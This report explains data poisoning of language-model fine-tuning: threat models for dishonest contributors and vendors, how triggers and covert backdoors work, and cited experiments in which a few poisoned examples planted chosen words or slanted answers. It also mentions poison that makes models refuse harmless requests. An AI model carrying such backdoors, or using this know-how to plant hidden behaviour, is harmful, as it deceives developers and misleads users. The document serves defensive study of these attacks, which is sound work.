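# Fine-tuning language models on data from untrusted contributors: threat model and defences

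## How fine-tuning works and where outside data enters

A language model is a program that takes in text and works out, one small piece at a time, what text should follow. The pieces (tokens) are mostly words or parts of words, and the model's behaviour rests on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A few companies and research groups train such models from scratch, on enormous collections of text and at great cost. Most other organisations start from a finished one. A developer, meaning the organisation that wants a model for some task and will answer for the result, takes an existing model and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of that task. This further training is fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is the base model. (Some authors keep "base model" for a model with no training in following instructions. Here it covers any starting point, a polished chat assistant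 included.)

Developers fine-tune a model when a written prompt doesn't reliably produce the behaviour they want. Google Cloud recommends it for fixed output formats, habits such as when to be terse or verbose, and behaviour that is hard to put into words. Few developers can write all the training examples themselves, so the rest come from contractors, volunteers, customers and other models. Anyone who contributes examples can therefore influence what the finished model does, accidentally or maliciously.

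### From a training example to changed weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the usual kind, each example pairs a prompt with the response the model should give. Suppose an insurer wants an assistant for its claims handlers. One prompt might be a customer's letter about a burst pipe with a request to summarise it, and the response would be the summary a good handler would write. Of the insurer's 20,000 pairs, its own staff wrote 12,000, a labelling vendor's 60 workers wrote 6,000 (100 each), and 2,000 came from a public dataset.

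Useful datasets can be far smaller than that. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500.

The training software feeds the model a prompt and part of the response, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. It does this for every token of the response and adds up the errors:

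loss = −log p(token 1 | prompt) − log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) − …

A token the model gave a 1% chance adds about 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms), and a token it gave a 50% chance adds about 0.7. The software then calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. The learning rate sets the step size. In practice the software averages over a batch of examples before each step, and it usually goes through the whole dataset several times. Each pass is called an epoch. Training makes the written response more probable after that prompt, and also after similar prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. No step in the procedure depends on whether the response was right or who wrote it.

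LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method from 2021, trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, and full fine-tuning adjusts every entry in them. LoRA freezes each matrix W that it adapts and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has nearly 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A higher rank makes B and A larger and allows a wider range of changes to the model.

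LoRA uses the same examples and loss but stores the learned changes in a small separate file, the adapter. The developer can detach the adapter to recover the exact base model.

### How a few hundred examples teach a habit

Suppose that 300 of the insurer's 20,000 prompts begin with the words "phone summary", because handlers on the phone want something they can read aloud. The responses to those prompts are two sentences long, while all the others fill a paragraph. After training, the assistant will very likely write two sentences when a prompt includes those words and a paragraph otherwise. It learns this without being given a rule, because the words are the best available predictor of response length and using them lowers the loss.

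Just 1.5% of the data is enough because the base model could already write a two-sentence summary, so training only had to attach that ability to a cue. The model also sees the 300 examples often, since a batch of 128 contains about two of them on average. The other 19,700 examples do little to counteract this training because none of them contains the cue.

Adding a lot of ordinary data may do little to remove a habit that a model shows only when a particular phrase appears. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) uses a much simpler model to explain why. The model is a classifier that has one weight for each word or phrase and adds up the weights of those in the input. A training example changes only the weights of the phrases it contains, so examples without "phone summary" leave that phrase's weight unchanged, however many there are. A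 large language model is more complicated because all phrases share its weights, but the classifier helps explain why the habit may persist.

Even in the harmless case, the model learns whatever feature of the prompt predicts the response, whether or not anyone intended the connection. Suppose the phone team handles all the motor claims. Then "phone summary" and "this is about a car" predict short responses equally well, and nothing in the data shows which one the model should use. It may learn either, or some mixture. The insurer would find out only by testing the model on a motor claim without the words "phone summary".

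### Poisoned examples, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned example is a training example that someone inserted or altered to change the trained model's behaviour for an attacker's purpose. The poison count is the number of such examples, and the poison fraction is that number divided by the size of the whole dataset. If one of the vendor's workers poisoned all 100 of their examples, the insurer's dataset would have a poison count of 100 and a poison fraction of 0.5%.

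A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The short phone summary fits this definition, but in practice people use the word for behaviour that an attacker planted and the developer doesn't know about. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, survey triggers that range from single tokens to long text templates, topics and cues that work across languages. They conclude that a trigger is better understood as a class of conditional patterns than as one string. A defender who searches the data only for odd-looking words can therefore miss some triggers.

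Some poisoned data shifts the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts without a trigger, for instance by making the model refuse reasonable requests more often.

Researchers measure the effect by the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the attack uses a trigger, the test prompts contain it. For example, if the insurer's model misbehaves on 150 of 200 test letters that contain the trigger, the rate is 75%. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers and counted only inputs whose correct answer differed from the one the attacker wanted, because otherwise a correct answer would count as a successful attack. They also reported that accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. When the poison has no trigger, researchers must also measure the rate on an unpoisoned model, because a model may occasionally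 mention a brand even if nobody trained it to.

Concern about fine-tuning data took its present form in papers from 2023. Data poisoning is older, and Xu and colleagues cite attacks on Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, but developers had since begun training general-purpose models on instructions from many contributors. Wan and colleagues showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples could teach a model to associate a chosen phrase with a positive verdict, even in tasks whose training data was not poisoned. Xu and colleagues changed only the task instructions, not the inputs or labels, and reached attack success rates above 90% on four datasets. They also implanted backdoors in Llama 2 models trained with LoRA. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes experiments that taught models to mention a brand or decline harmless requests in free-form answers, without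 a trigger phrase. The models in these papers are now old, and several were small. Li and colleagues later found that an attack's success depends heavily on the model, so the 2023 figures are good evidence that the attacks are possible but a poor guide to how well they would work on a current model.

### The routes by which outside data arrives

Outside data can enter through a labelling vendor, a company that hires people to write or correct examples. A vendor is a supplier, meaning an outside organisation that delivers a whole dataset or a large block of one. The insurer has a contract with its vendor but probably none with the 60 workers, and it may not know their names. Each worker is still a contributor, with 100 examples in the final dataset.

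Good instruction data is expensive, as Xu and colleagues note, and organisations often turn to crowds to get it. Volunteers can sign up anonymously for some of these projects, which *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes as an added risk. Organisers may know a contributor only by an account, and one person can have several.

Public datasets contain work by people the developer has never dealt with, and many combine other collections. Wan and colleagues cite Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection to which anyone could submit tasks, and FLAN-PaLM, a model that Google fine-tuned on more than a thousand open datasets. The insurer's 2,000 public examples arrive as a single download but could come from a great many authors.

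Users also contribute data, often without realizing it. OpenAI built part of the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from prompts that people typed into its website, and its current guide lists historical and logged data as good sources of examples. Users also contribute indirectly through feedback. When a developer trains on the responses that users rated highly, users decide which responses become examples, even though they wrote none of them.

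Some fine-tuning data consists of responses generated by another model. In distillation, as OpenAI describes it, the developer refines a prompt for a large model until its answers are good, stores the answers, selects the ones that meet the criteria and trains a smaller model on them. Microsoft has called the rise of this practice one of the most powerful trends among its fine-tuning customers. Distillation replaces many human authors with one model, but outsiders can still influence the data. They may supply the prompts, and anyone who can influence the larger model or its input can affect thousands of responses at once.

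Recorded agent sessions are harder to keep track of. An agent is a model that acts by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payments system, and a developer can turn logs of its successful sessions into training data. The format already allows this. In a sample file from OpenAI, the user asks about the weather in a city, and the correct response is a call to a weather function with the city and temperature unit filled in. A real session would also contain the web pages, emails and documents that the tools returned, much of it written by strangers who never signed up as contributors. Training on these sessions also teaches the model to take actions, whereas ordinary examples only teach it to write text.

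Even the 12,000 staff examples contain outside text. Customers wrote the letters in the prompts, and an employee may have used a chatbot to draft the response. A label such as "written by staff" identifies who submitted the example, who may not have written it.

### Hosted services and self-run training

A developer can upload its dataset to a provider, which trains and serves the model, or it can download an open-weight model (one whose publisher has released the weights) and train it on its own or rented machines. Several defences need access to the weights or the training process, so this choice determines which ones the developer can use later.

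Hosted services check what customers send them, to varying degrees. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on its Azure service. Before training, the service scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and fails the job if it finds any above a set severity. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many responses are harmful in the same categories. Customers can't change the thresholds. The page names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so it may not describe how Microsoft treats newer models.

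OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including harassment, illicit advice and propaganda, and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. It also excludes uploaded images that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, according to its *Vision fine-tuning*. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning describes no such check for text, but the company has evidently used one. According to an error message a customer quotes in a thread on its developer forum, *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, OpenAI's moderation system blocked a file for containing too many examples that broke its usage policies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, leaves more to the customer. Its *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises users of its Bedrock service to set up alerts for jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a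 model out of its safety rules) and for sensitive information in training files.

All of these checks target overtly harmful content. A poisoned example that nudges a claims assistant towards one repair firm contains no violence or hate, so passing an upload check is not evidence that the data is free of poison.

Access to fine-tuning is also shrinking for OpenAI's models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Microsoft has kept some of the same models open for longer. On its Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o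 and gpt-4o-mini*, promised that existing customers could train those two models until at least the end of September 2026, and gave new customers until 31 March to join. In July 2026, Google Cloud's guide listed Gemini 3.5 Flash as available for new fine-tuning jobs.

| | Hosted fine-tuning service | Own training of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer can inspect | Its dataset, the training metrics and the model's responses. OpenAI keeps checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from the last three epochs. Customers of Microsoft's serverless service cannot download the fine-tuned model. | The dataset, every weight before and after training, the model's internal activity on any input, and the effect of single examples on the loss |
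| What it can change | The data, the choice among the base models on offer, and a few settings. Google Cloud offers the number of epochs, the learning rate and the adapter size, which governs how many parameters the job trains. | All of that, plus the loss itself, the order of the examples, which weights to train, the LoRA rank, and the weights after training |
| What it can test | Responses to any prompts the provider allows | Responses to any prompts, and methods that need the weights |
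| Who else checks | Microsoft screens data and finished model for harmful content; OpenAI tests the finished model and screens images. | Nobody, unless the developer arranges it |
| Open to newcomers | OpenAI: no, since 7 May 2026. davevoutila: for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on Foundry, only until 31 March 2026. Google Cloud: new jobs on offer in July 2026. | Yes, within the model's licence |

The columns overlap somewhat. Microsoft's hosted service also fine-tunes open-weight models, including some from Mistral. A developer that fine-tunes one of these models there gives up control over the training run, but it could still download the original weights and repeat the training on its own machines if it came to suspect the data.

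## Who the attacker is and what they are assumed to control

Dozens of people supply the insurer's 20,000 examples, and the harm a dishonest one could do depends on what that person has access to. A contractor who writes 100 examples for the vendor could do less harm than a manager there who can alter all 6,000 of the vendor's examples, and far less than someone who can change the training software. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, a written list of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Some attacks may need more access than a contractor has, and a defence that stops a contractor may fail against the vendor.

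### The formal model

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning data, divide the training set into a clean part and a poisoned part:

D_train = D_clean ∪ D_poison

The training set has N clean examples and M poisoned ones, with M much smaller than N. Each example is a pair (x, y) of a prompt and a response. The attacker chooses the M poisoned pairs and submits them. The developer then trains on all the data without the attacker's involvement, using its own software and settings. M is the poison count, and M / (N + M) is the poison fraction. With one dishonest worker at the vendor, M is 100, N is 19,900 and the poison fraction is 0.5%.

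M counts examples, but the training loss sums errors over tokens, so long examples can weigh more than short ones. In one of Sun and colleagues' set-ups, 10 poisoned pairs made up about 1% of the examples and 1.8% of the tokens. A worker whose responses were twice the usual length would supply about 1% of the insurer's response text.

The attacker also has to act before the defender. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the defender can inspect both the dataset and the trained model after the attack and adapt its methods to what it finds. A contributor who has already delivered 100 examples can't rewrite them if the insurer later buys a better screening tool.

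### What the attacker can do

The attacker's basic power is to add or change training examples. Sun and colleagues allow their attacker only to insert new examples, while Souly and colleagues let theirs change a fixed number of existing ones in any way. For a paid worker the two are nearly equivalent, because the vendor has assigned that worker 100 examples, so each poisoned example replaces an honest one and the dataset still has 20,000. But someone who can edit other people's examples, such as a reviewer at the vendor or a person using a reviewer's stolen login, could poison examples that carry an honest worker's name, and the insurer would then investigate the wrong person.

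Some contributors control only the prompt in each training example. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes direct submission, in which the contributor supplies both prompt and response, from hosted interaction, in which people talk to a model and its provider keeps some of the conversations for training. In hosted interaction, the model writes the responses. The vendor's workers submit directly. If the insurer later trained on its handlers' conversations with the assistant, each handler would control only the prompts.

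An attacker could also leave examples out. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all published attacks insert or substitute text, and it calls for more work on deletion. One worker gains little by withholding 100 examples. But a vendor could drop every example in which a handler refers a suspicious claim to the fraud team, and a reviewer would find no bad examples among those delivered.

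Attackers also differ in what they know. Li and colleagues distinguish knowledge of the task and its data, of the developer's training set-up, and of the developer's defences. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* the attacker knows only the purpose or domain of the fine-tuning, not which base model the developer uses. A vendor's worker would know about this much, since the instructions for writing insurance summaries reveal the task. Fendley and colleagues observe that data-poisoning researchers often assume the attacker also knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the attacker rehearse. A worker without that knowledge could practise on a public model, but success varies greatly between models, and the worker may get only one attempt on the developer's model.

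Knowledge of the defences can leak through ordinary management. If the vendor explains why it rejected each example, a dishonest worker learns what the reviewers look for. Companies have already met a milder form of this problem, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which is based on reporting by 404 Media in September 2026. Guidelines for reviewing contractors' work on OpenAI projects forbid reviewers to tell a contractor why they suspect the use of AI, because contractors who know the signs can hide them more easily.

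The number of accounts sets the size of M. If each account may deliver q examples and the attacker runs a accounts, then

M = a × q

Sun and colleagues state the amount of data their attacker can poison as a percentage, and Souly and colleagues state it as a count. Neither group works out how many accounts or people the attacker would need to get that many examples accepted. A developer should work this out, because it can limit accounts and quotas directly. With the vendor's quota of 100 examples per account, an attacker who wants 500 poisoned examples needs five accounts, or one account and four willing colleagues. In a volunteer project with no quota, one account may be enough.

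Finally, the attacker may or may not have access to the finished model. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* and *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker can prompt the deployed model and read its answers but cannot see its weights. Both papers study attackers who want to extract other people's training data, which requires reading the answers. An attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour towards others may need no access. For example, Sun and colleagues' poison has no trigger and takes effect whenever any user asks for the targeted task.

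A backdoor works only if someone puts its trigger into the input. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker cannot access the deployed model's inputs, so the attack depends on users who happen to write in the triggering way. This assumption would be hard to maintain for the claims assistant, because anyone with a policy can send the insurer a letter that becomes part of the prompt. The vendor's worker could therefore supply a trigger without a login, although they would probably never see the resulting summary.

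### What stays out of the attacker's reach

Researchers who study data poisoning normally assume that the attacker controls only the data. Sun and colleagues' attacker can't control the base model's weights, the training algorithm, the order of the examples or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Liu and colleagues also assume no control over the model's architecture or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

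*Loss Landscape Poisoning* compares this attacker with one who has direct access to the training process, and describes that much access as potentially unrealistic outside federated learning. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own machines and send their updates to a central server, so a malicious participant controls part of the training. The insurer collects all its examples and trains in one place, and none of its contributors has access to the training code.

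Most of the insurer's defences depend on these exclusions. The insurer can shuffle the examples, choose the number of epochs, keep a copy of the original weights and test the result in private, and the attacker cannot control any of this.

The attacker can't choose the training settings, but experiments sometimes use settings that favour the attack. Sun and colleagues trained for up to six epochs so that the poison could take full effect, while Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for one. The PoisonForge figures may therefore not apply unchanged to a developer who trains for only one or two epochs. Liu and colleagues claim success only under standard training settings, on text-only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their attacker does not control the settings but relies on the developer to choose ordinary ones, as most developers probably will.

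### A wanted behaviour, and normal behaviour elsewhere

The attacker wants the model to do a particular thing on some prompts and to behave normally on all the rest. To write this down, let f be the trained model, and let S(x, f(x)) be 1 if the response to prompt x shows the wanted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Sun and colleagues define success by two averages:

average of S over targeted prompts → 1

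average of S over all other prompts → 0

The first average is the attack success rate. Sun and colleagues call the second the spillover rate. They add a condition that is not in the formulas, which is that the model should perform about as well on other tasks as a model trained only on clean data.

An attacker cares about the second average because users and testers mostly send ordinary prompts. If the claims assistant recommended one repair firm in every summary, including those of claims for stolen bicycles, a handler would notice within a day. Souly and colleagues also measure precision more finely, by testing the model on prompts that contain a phrase similar to the trigger. A well-hidden backdoor should stay inactive on these prompts, because the fewer phrases that activate it, the less likely anyone is to find it by accident.

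Li and colleagues list further aims an attacker can have: persistence through later training, general damage to the model's safety behaviour, and transfer to other languages or tasks. They note that individual studies don't pursue all of these at once. Extraction attacks differ because the attacker wants information. The insurer should keep these attacks in mind, because its staff built 12,000 examples from real customers' letters, and a contributor might be more interested in those customers than in the assistant's behaviour.

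### How the published assumptions differ

| Study | Power over the data | Amount | Other stated limits and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Inserts new examples | About 1%, with some tests at 2% | No control of weights, algorithm, example order or system prompt |
| Souly and colleagues | Changes existing examples in any way | A fixed number, whatever the size of the dataset | Must keep the backdoor covert |
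| Liu and colleagues | Adds altered copies of clean examples, as a third-party data provider | A small share; 1% in the experiments | No control of architecture, training or later inputs |
| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | Writes whole examples, or only the prompts | A small share | Knows the domain but not the base model; can query the deployed model |
| *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, data-poisoning case | Contributes examples | A small set | Never sees the loss function or the weights; can query the deployed model |

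A count of examples describes what a contributor controls better than a percentage of the dataset does. If the insurer's staff wrote another 12,000 examples, the dishonest worker's share would fall from 0.5% to about 0.3%, but the worker would still have delivered 100. Souly and colleagues report that attack success in their experiments depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so a percentage could make a large dataset look safer than it is.

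The studies also make assumptions about the clean data. Sun and colleagues draw their 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, which must not include the targeted task. The attacker's 10 examples are therefore only 1% of the dataset but all of the fine-tuning data for that task. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues pair every poisoned example with an honest one, in which a harmful question without the trigger is followed by a refusal. Neither arrangement looks much like the insurer's data. A worker who poisoned summaries of burst-pipe letters would be competing with all the honest summaries of such letters from staff and colleagues. The PoisonForge results fit best where only one contributor covers a subject, for instance if the vendor gave a single worker all the letters about damaged boats.

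A supplier who controls the whole dataset has none of these problems. Fendley and colleagues define data poisoning broadly enough to include this case: the attacker provides the data, and the victim trains on it with its own procedure. Such a supplier chooses to keep M small to avoid notice. It knows every other example, can leave out honest ones that would work against the poison, and can make sure that no one else covers the targeted subject. The insurer's vendor has only part of this control, since it supplies 30% of the dataset and can't see the rest. Experiments on an attacker with a 1% share are weak evidence of how safe a developer is from its main supplier.

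Fendley and colleagues recorded 34 traits for each of 65 papers on poisoning language models. They don't publish a count for every trait, but their discussion shows that the papers differ widely on a few. For example, some authors use "poisoning" only for attacks in which the victim trains on bad data, while others include attackers who train a poisoned model themselves and give it away. Authors also differ in what they assume the attacker knows about the model's task. Many never state this assumption, so Fendley and colleagues had to infer it from the experiments.

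The assumed amount of poisoned data also varies widely. The review cites one attack that needed 0.145% of a dataset and another that was tested at rates of up to 40%. In the insurer's dataset, those shares would be 29 and 8,000 examples. One worker could deliver 29 examples in an afternoon, but 8,000 is more than the entire vendor supplies.

Researchers also disagree about whether the poison has to look right to a person. Fendley and colleagues found 15 papers on "clean-label" attacks, in which a human reader would accept each poisoned example as correctly answered, compared with 35 on whether poison survives defences. The vendor's worker faces this restriction if a reviewer reads their summaries before delivery. Researchers who propose attacks that depend on plainly wrong answers are assuming that nobody reads the data, or that reviewers read only a sample. The word "stealthy" does not help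 sort the papers, because some authors use it for poison that is hard to spot and others for poison that makes up a small share of the data.

### Other attackers, and honest mistakes

Li and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can access training data, model weights, adapters or a fine-tuning service. The dishonest contributor belongs to the first group, the one most commonly assumed in the research they survey.

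The attacker can also be a customer who uploads data to a hosted fine-tuning service to remove the model's safety training. The victim is then the provider or the public. The customer controls the whole dataset and cannot hide among honest contributors. Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues found that a small number of adversarial examples can be enough to remove the safety training. The content checks that Microsoft and OpenAI run suit this threat better than they suit poisoning, because the customer's examples are often openly harmful. The insurer's own procedures don't address this threat, because the developer is the attacker.

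A publisher of tampered weights attacks before the developer collects any data. The publisher plants a backdoor in a base model or an adapter and waits for people to download it, so the developer's own dataset can be clean. Li and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays inactive until the user's ordinary fine-tuning activates it, which researchers have demonstrated on models of up to 3 billion parameters. The developer would see the model behave badly only after training and would naturally blame the training data. Training a different base model on the same data would help show whether the data or the downloaded weights caused the problem.

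Honest contributors who make mistakes can do damage without intending to. In tests by Li and colleagues, entirely benign fine-tuning examples weakened the safety behaviour of models already trained to follow instructions. A drop in refusals of harmful requests after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that there was an attack. Honest mistakes also tend to vary, while a poisoner's examples all train the model towards the same behaviour. This difference can help identify an attack, but it isn't reliable. If the vendor's instructions are ambiguous and half the workers misread them in the same way, their mistakes will be consistent too.

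In either case the insurer would have to find the bad examples and retrain. The contributor's other examples are probably fine if the bad ones came from an honest misunderstanding, but the insurer should trust none of them after a deliberate attack.

### Has anyone done this?

The evidence that poisoning works comes from researchers who added the poison to the data themselves, so they didn't have to get hired by a vendor, follow its instructions or satisfy its reviewers. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For data scraped from the web, they cite earlier work arguing that outsiders could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. For fine-tuning data, they say that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who write it, but that the feasibility of this has been studied less well.

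They also say that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that a commercial model usually goes through. The insurer cannot rely on such training to remove a backdoor, because it plans to deploy its assistant straight after fine-tuning.

In their survey, Li and colleagues doubt that an attacker seeking private data could write to a developer's dataset, since developers typically use strictly curated private data. But when discussing instruction data, they say that organisations typically depend on crowds and open-source communities, whose contributions are hard to vet. Both descriptions can apply to the same company. The insurer's 12,000 staff examples fit the first fairly well, and its 2,000 public examples fit the second.

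The nearest thing to a real case involves ratings. IBTimes Australia reports that an anonymous contractor, who had helped train models for several firms, told 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, and the article reports no measured effect. The account describes an insider acting in bad faith, which is the part of the threat model that sceptics might doubt most. However, the contractor was not trying to teach the model any particular behaviour, and was judging answers rather than writing them. The article also mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors, which makes it hard to know each of them well.

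An intruder who breaks into a data supplier might gain the supplier's power over the data without its knowledge, in which case the supplier's honesty is no protection. In 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, a company that provides expert-written data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, through a widely used piece of open-source software. According to Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach*, the hackers later released internal messages and videos, and observers believed they were after login credentials. The article raises the possibility of damage to data integrity but reports no altered training examples.

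Other groups have tried to influence models without contributing data directly. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that tries to get chatbots to repeat its propaganda. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who want to fill the web with material that will spoil future models. Both groups publish on the open web and hope that somebody collects their material, so they are evidence that attackers have a motive, but not that they have access to a training set. TechRadar adds that commercial chatbots are hard to poison because their makers filter so much data, and that the narrower systems used by hospitals and banks may be more attractive targets because they have smaller datasets and fewer checks. An insurer's claims assistant is also a narrow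 system of this kind.

None of these reports documents a contributor who used fine-tuning data to plant a chosen behaviour in a deployed model. This is only limited reassurance, because a successful attack leaves the model's behaviour normal on almost all inputs, so the victim may never notice, and a company that did would have little reason to announce it. There is good technical evidence that the attack works, but its frequency is unknown. The insurer is therefore justified in taking precautions in proportion to what the assistant could cost it, but not in treating 60 workers as suspects.

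### The threat model for the claims assistant

Suppose one of the vendor's workers has a financial interest in a repair firm and wants the assistant to recommend it when a customer reports water damage.

| Element | The vendor's worker |
|---|---|
| Victim | The insurer, which fine-tunes and deploys the assistant |
| Dataset | 20,000 examples: 12,000 from staff, 6,000 from the vendor, 2,000 from a public dataset |
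| Poison count and fraction | At most 100 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset (1.7% of the vendor's delivery) |
| Power over the data | Writes both prompt and response in their own 100 examples; cannot edit or remove anyone else's |
| Accounts | One |
| Knowledge | The vendor's instructions and the general purpose of the assistant; not the base model, the training settings, the other 19,900 examples or the insurer's tests |
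| Access to the finished assistant | No login; can send in a letter as a customer, but probably can't see the summary |
| Out of reach | Training code, hyperparameters, weights, example order, system prompt and other customers' letters |
| Wanted behaviour | Summaries of water-damage letters recommend the worker's chosen firm |
| Normal behaviour elsewhere | All other summaries are as accurate as those of an assistant trained without the 100 examples |
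| How the insurer would measure it | The share of test letters about water damage whose summaries recommend the firm, compared with the same share for an assistant trained without this worker's data |

The worker may have less power than the table shows. If the vendor hands out the letters and asks only for summaries, the worker can't choose the prompts, and may receive just three or four letters about water damage among the 100. A reviewer who knows that summaries should not recommend firms would reject the poisoned ones immediately.

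The number of accounts is the entry most likely to understate what the attacker controls. The insurer sees 60 worker numbers in the vendor's file and assumes they belong to 60 people. If one person holds three of those accounts, the poison count rises to 300 and the fraction to 1.5%. Only the vendor can know whether accounts are shared in this way.

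## What poisoned examples can do and how many it takes

The vendor's dishonest worker controls 100 examples, half a percent of the insurer's data. Researchers have changed a model's behaviour with fewer examples. In other experiments, thousands of poisoned examples had no effect until the researchers added honest ones.

### A chosen word in one kind of writing

The worker wants a firm's name to appear in summaries of one kind of letter. In PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues tested something similar with poems. They mixed 10 poisoned examples of writing a poem from a title with 1,000 honest examples of other tasks, then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mixture. The poisoned poems mentioned a particular year, animal, place or person, or in some versions any member of a category, such as countries in Central America. An attack succeeded if the model's poem for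 a new title contained the chosen word or a member of the category.

Across all 12 models and 16 versions of the attack, the average success rate was 38.8%. The best version for each model succeeded more than 70% of the time in 11 of the models, reaching 91.5% in Qwen-3-8B. Mistral-7B was the most resistant, with an average of 25.9% and a maximum of 57.1%. There was no clear relationship between model size and vulnerability. The maximums were selected after all 16 versions had been tested, so a worker with one attempt should expect a success rate closer to the average.

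The developer would have had trouble noticing the poisoning. On 50 other tasks, the chosen content appeared in about 0.5% of responses, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the task, averaging 22.0% when the model had to expand a short summary into a story and 12.3% when it had to build a story around supplied facts. Sun and colleagues think that a task which gives the model less freedom also leaves less room for the attacker's content. This would favour the insurer, since a claims summary has to follow its source closely. But short responses were easier to poison than long ones (33.7% at 100 words and 11.4% at 1,000, in versions with a single mention), and claims summaries are short. None of the tasks was summarisation, so the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger for the insurer.

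When the researchers doubled the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20 for one model on the fact-based task, the attack's success rate rose in seven of the eight versions, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%. In the eighth it fell from 19.6% to 9.0%, which they attributed to the random choice of examples.

The models sometimes generalised beyond the poisoned examples. In one version, the 10 poisoned poems contained seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the few they had seen. A developer who finds suspicious examples and tests the model only for their exact words could therefore miss part of the effect.

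These figures come from LoRA, with the loss computed on the responses only. In three of the models, full fine-tuning cut the average from 43.1% to 4.7%, and including the prompts in the loss cut it from 38.6% to 17.7%. The full fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate ten times lower. Other experiments have found that a lower learning rate weakens poison by itself, so full fine-tuning may explain only part of the drop from 43.1% to 4.7%.

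### Slanted answers on one topic

An attacker can also target a topic instead of a task. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned the training data of Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model built from Llama. The poisoned examples paired questions about a topic with slanted answers. After training, the model answered questions on that topic as if each one ended with a hidden instruction to be negative, which is why the attack is called "virtual prompt injection". The topic acts as the trigger, so ordinary users activate the behaviour by asking about it.

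Poisoning 520 of the about 52,000 examples in Alpaca's dataset raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 44.5%, about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, and about abortion from 10% to 32%. The researchers suspect that answers about OpenAI were easier to change than answers about abortion because the base model's training data already contained a great deal about abortion and little about OpenAI.

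Far fewer poisoned examples were enough to have a visible effect. With 26 poisoned examples, 26% of the answers to the Biden questions were negative, and with 52, 40% were. Using more than 520 did not raise the share further, probably because some of the test questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, which leave little room for a slant.

The number of poisoned examples needed to teach one behaviour is a poor guide to the number needed for another. Yan and colleagues also taught the model to insert a harmless line of code into its Python answers. This started to work at about 260 poisoned examples, ten times as many as the slant needed, and 520 raised the success rate to 39.6%. They suggest that the line was harder to learn because it was unrelated to the request and could go anywhere in the program.

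The slant spread little beyond its target, and negative answers about Kamala Harris rose only from 0% to 1.5%. Some rates were high even without poisoning. The unpoisoned model answered negatively about Donald Trump 35.5% of the time. It answered positively about OpenAI 82% of the time, so poisoning for a positive slant raised that rate by only 15 points, to 97%.

The poison did lower the quality of the model's answers about Biden, which GPT-4 rated at 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3. GPT-4's ratings of answers to general questions barely changed, so tests on general questions would have missed the drop.

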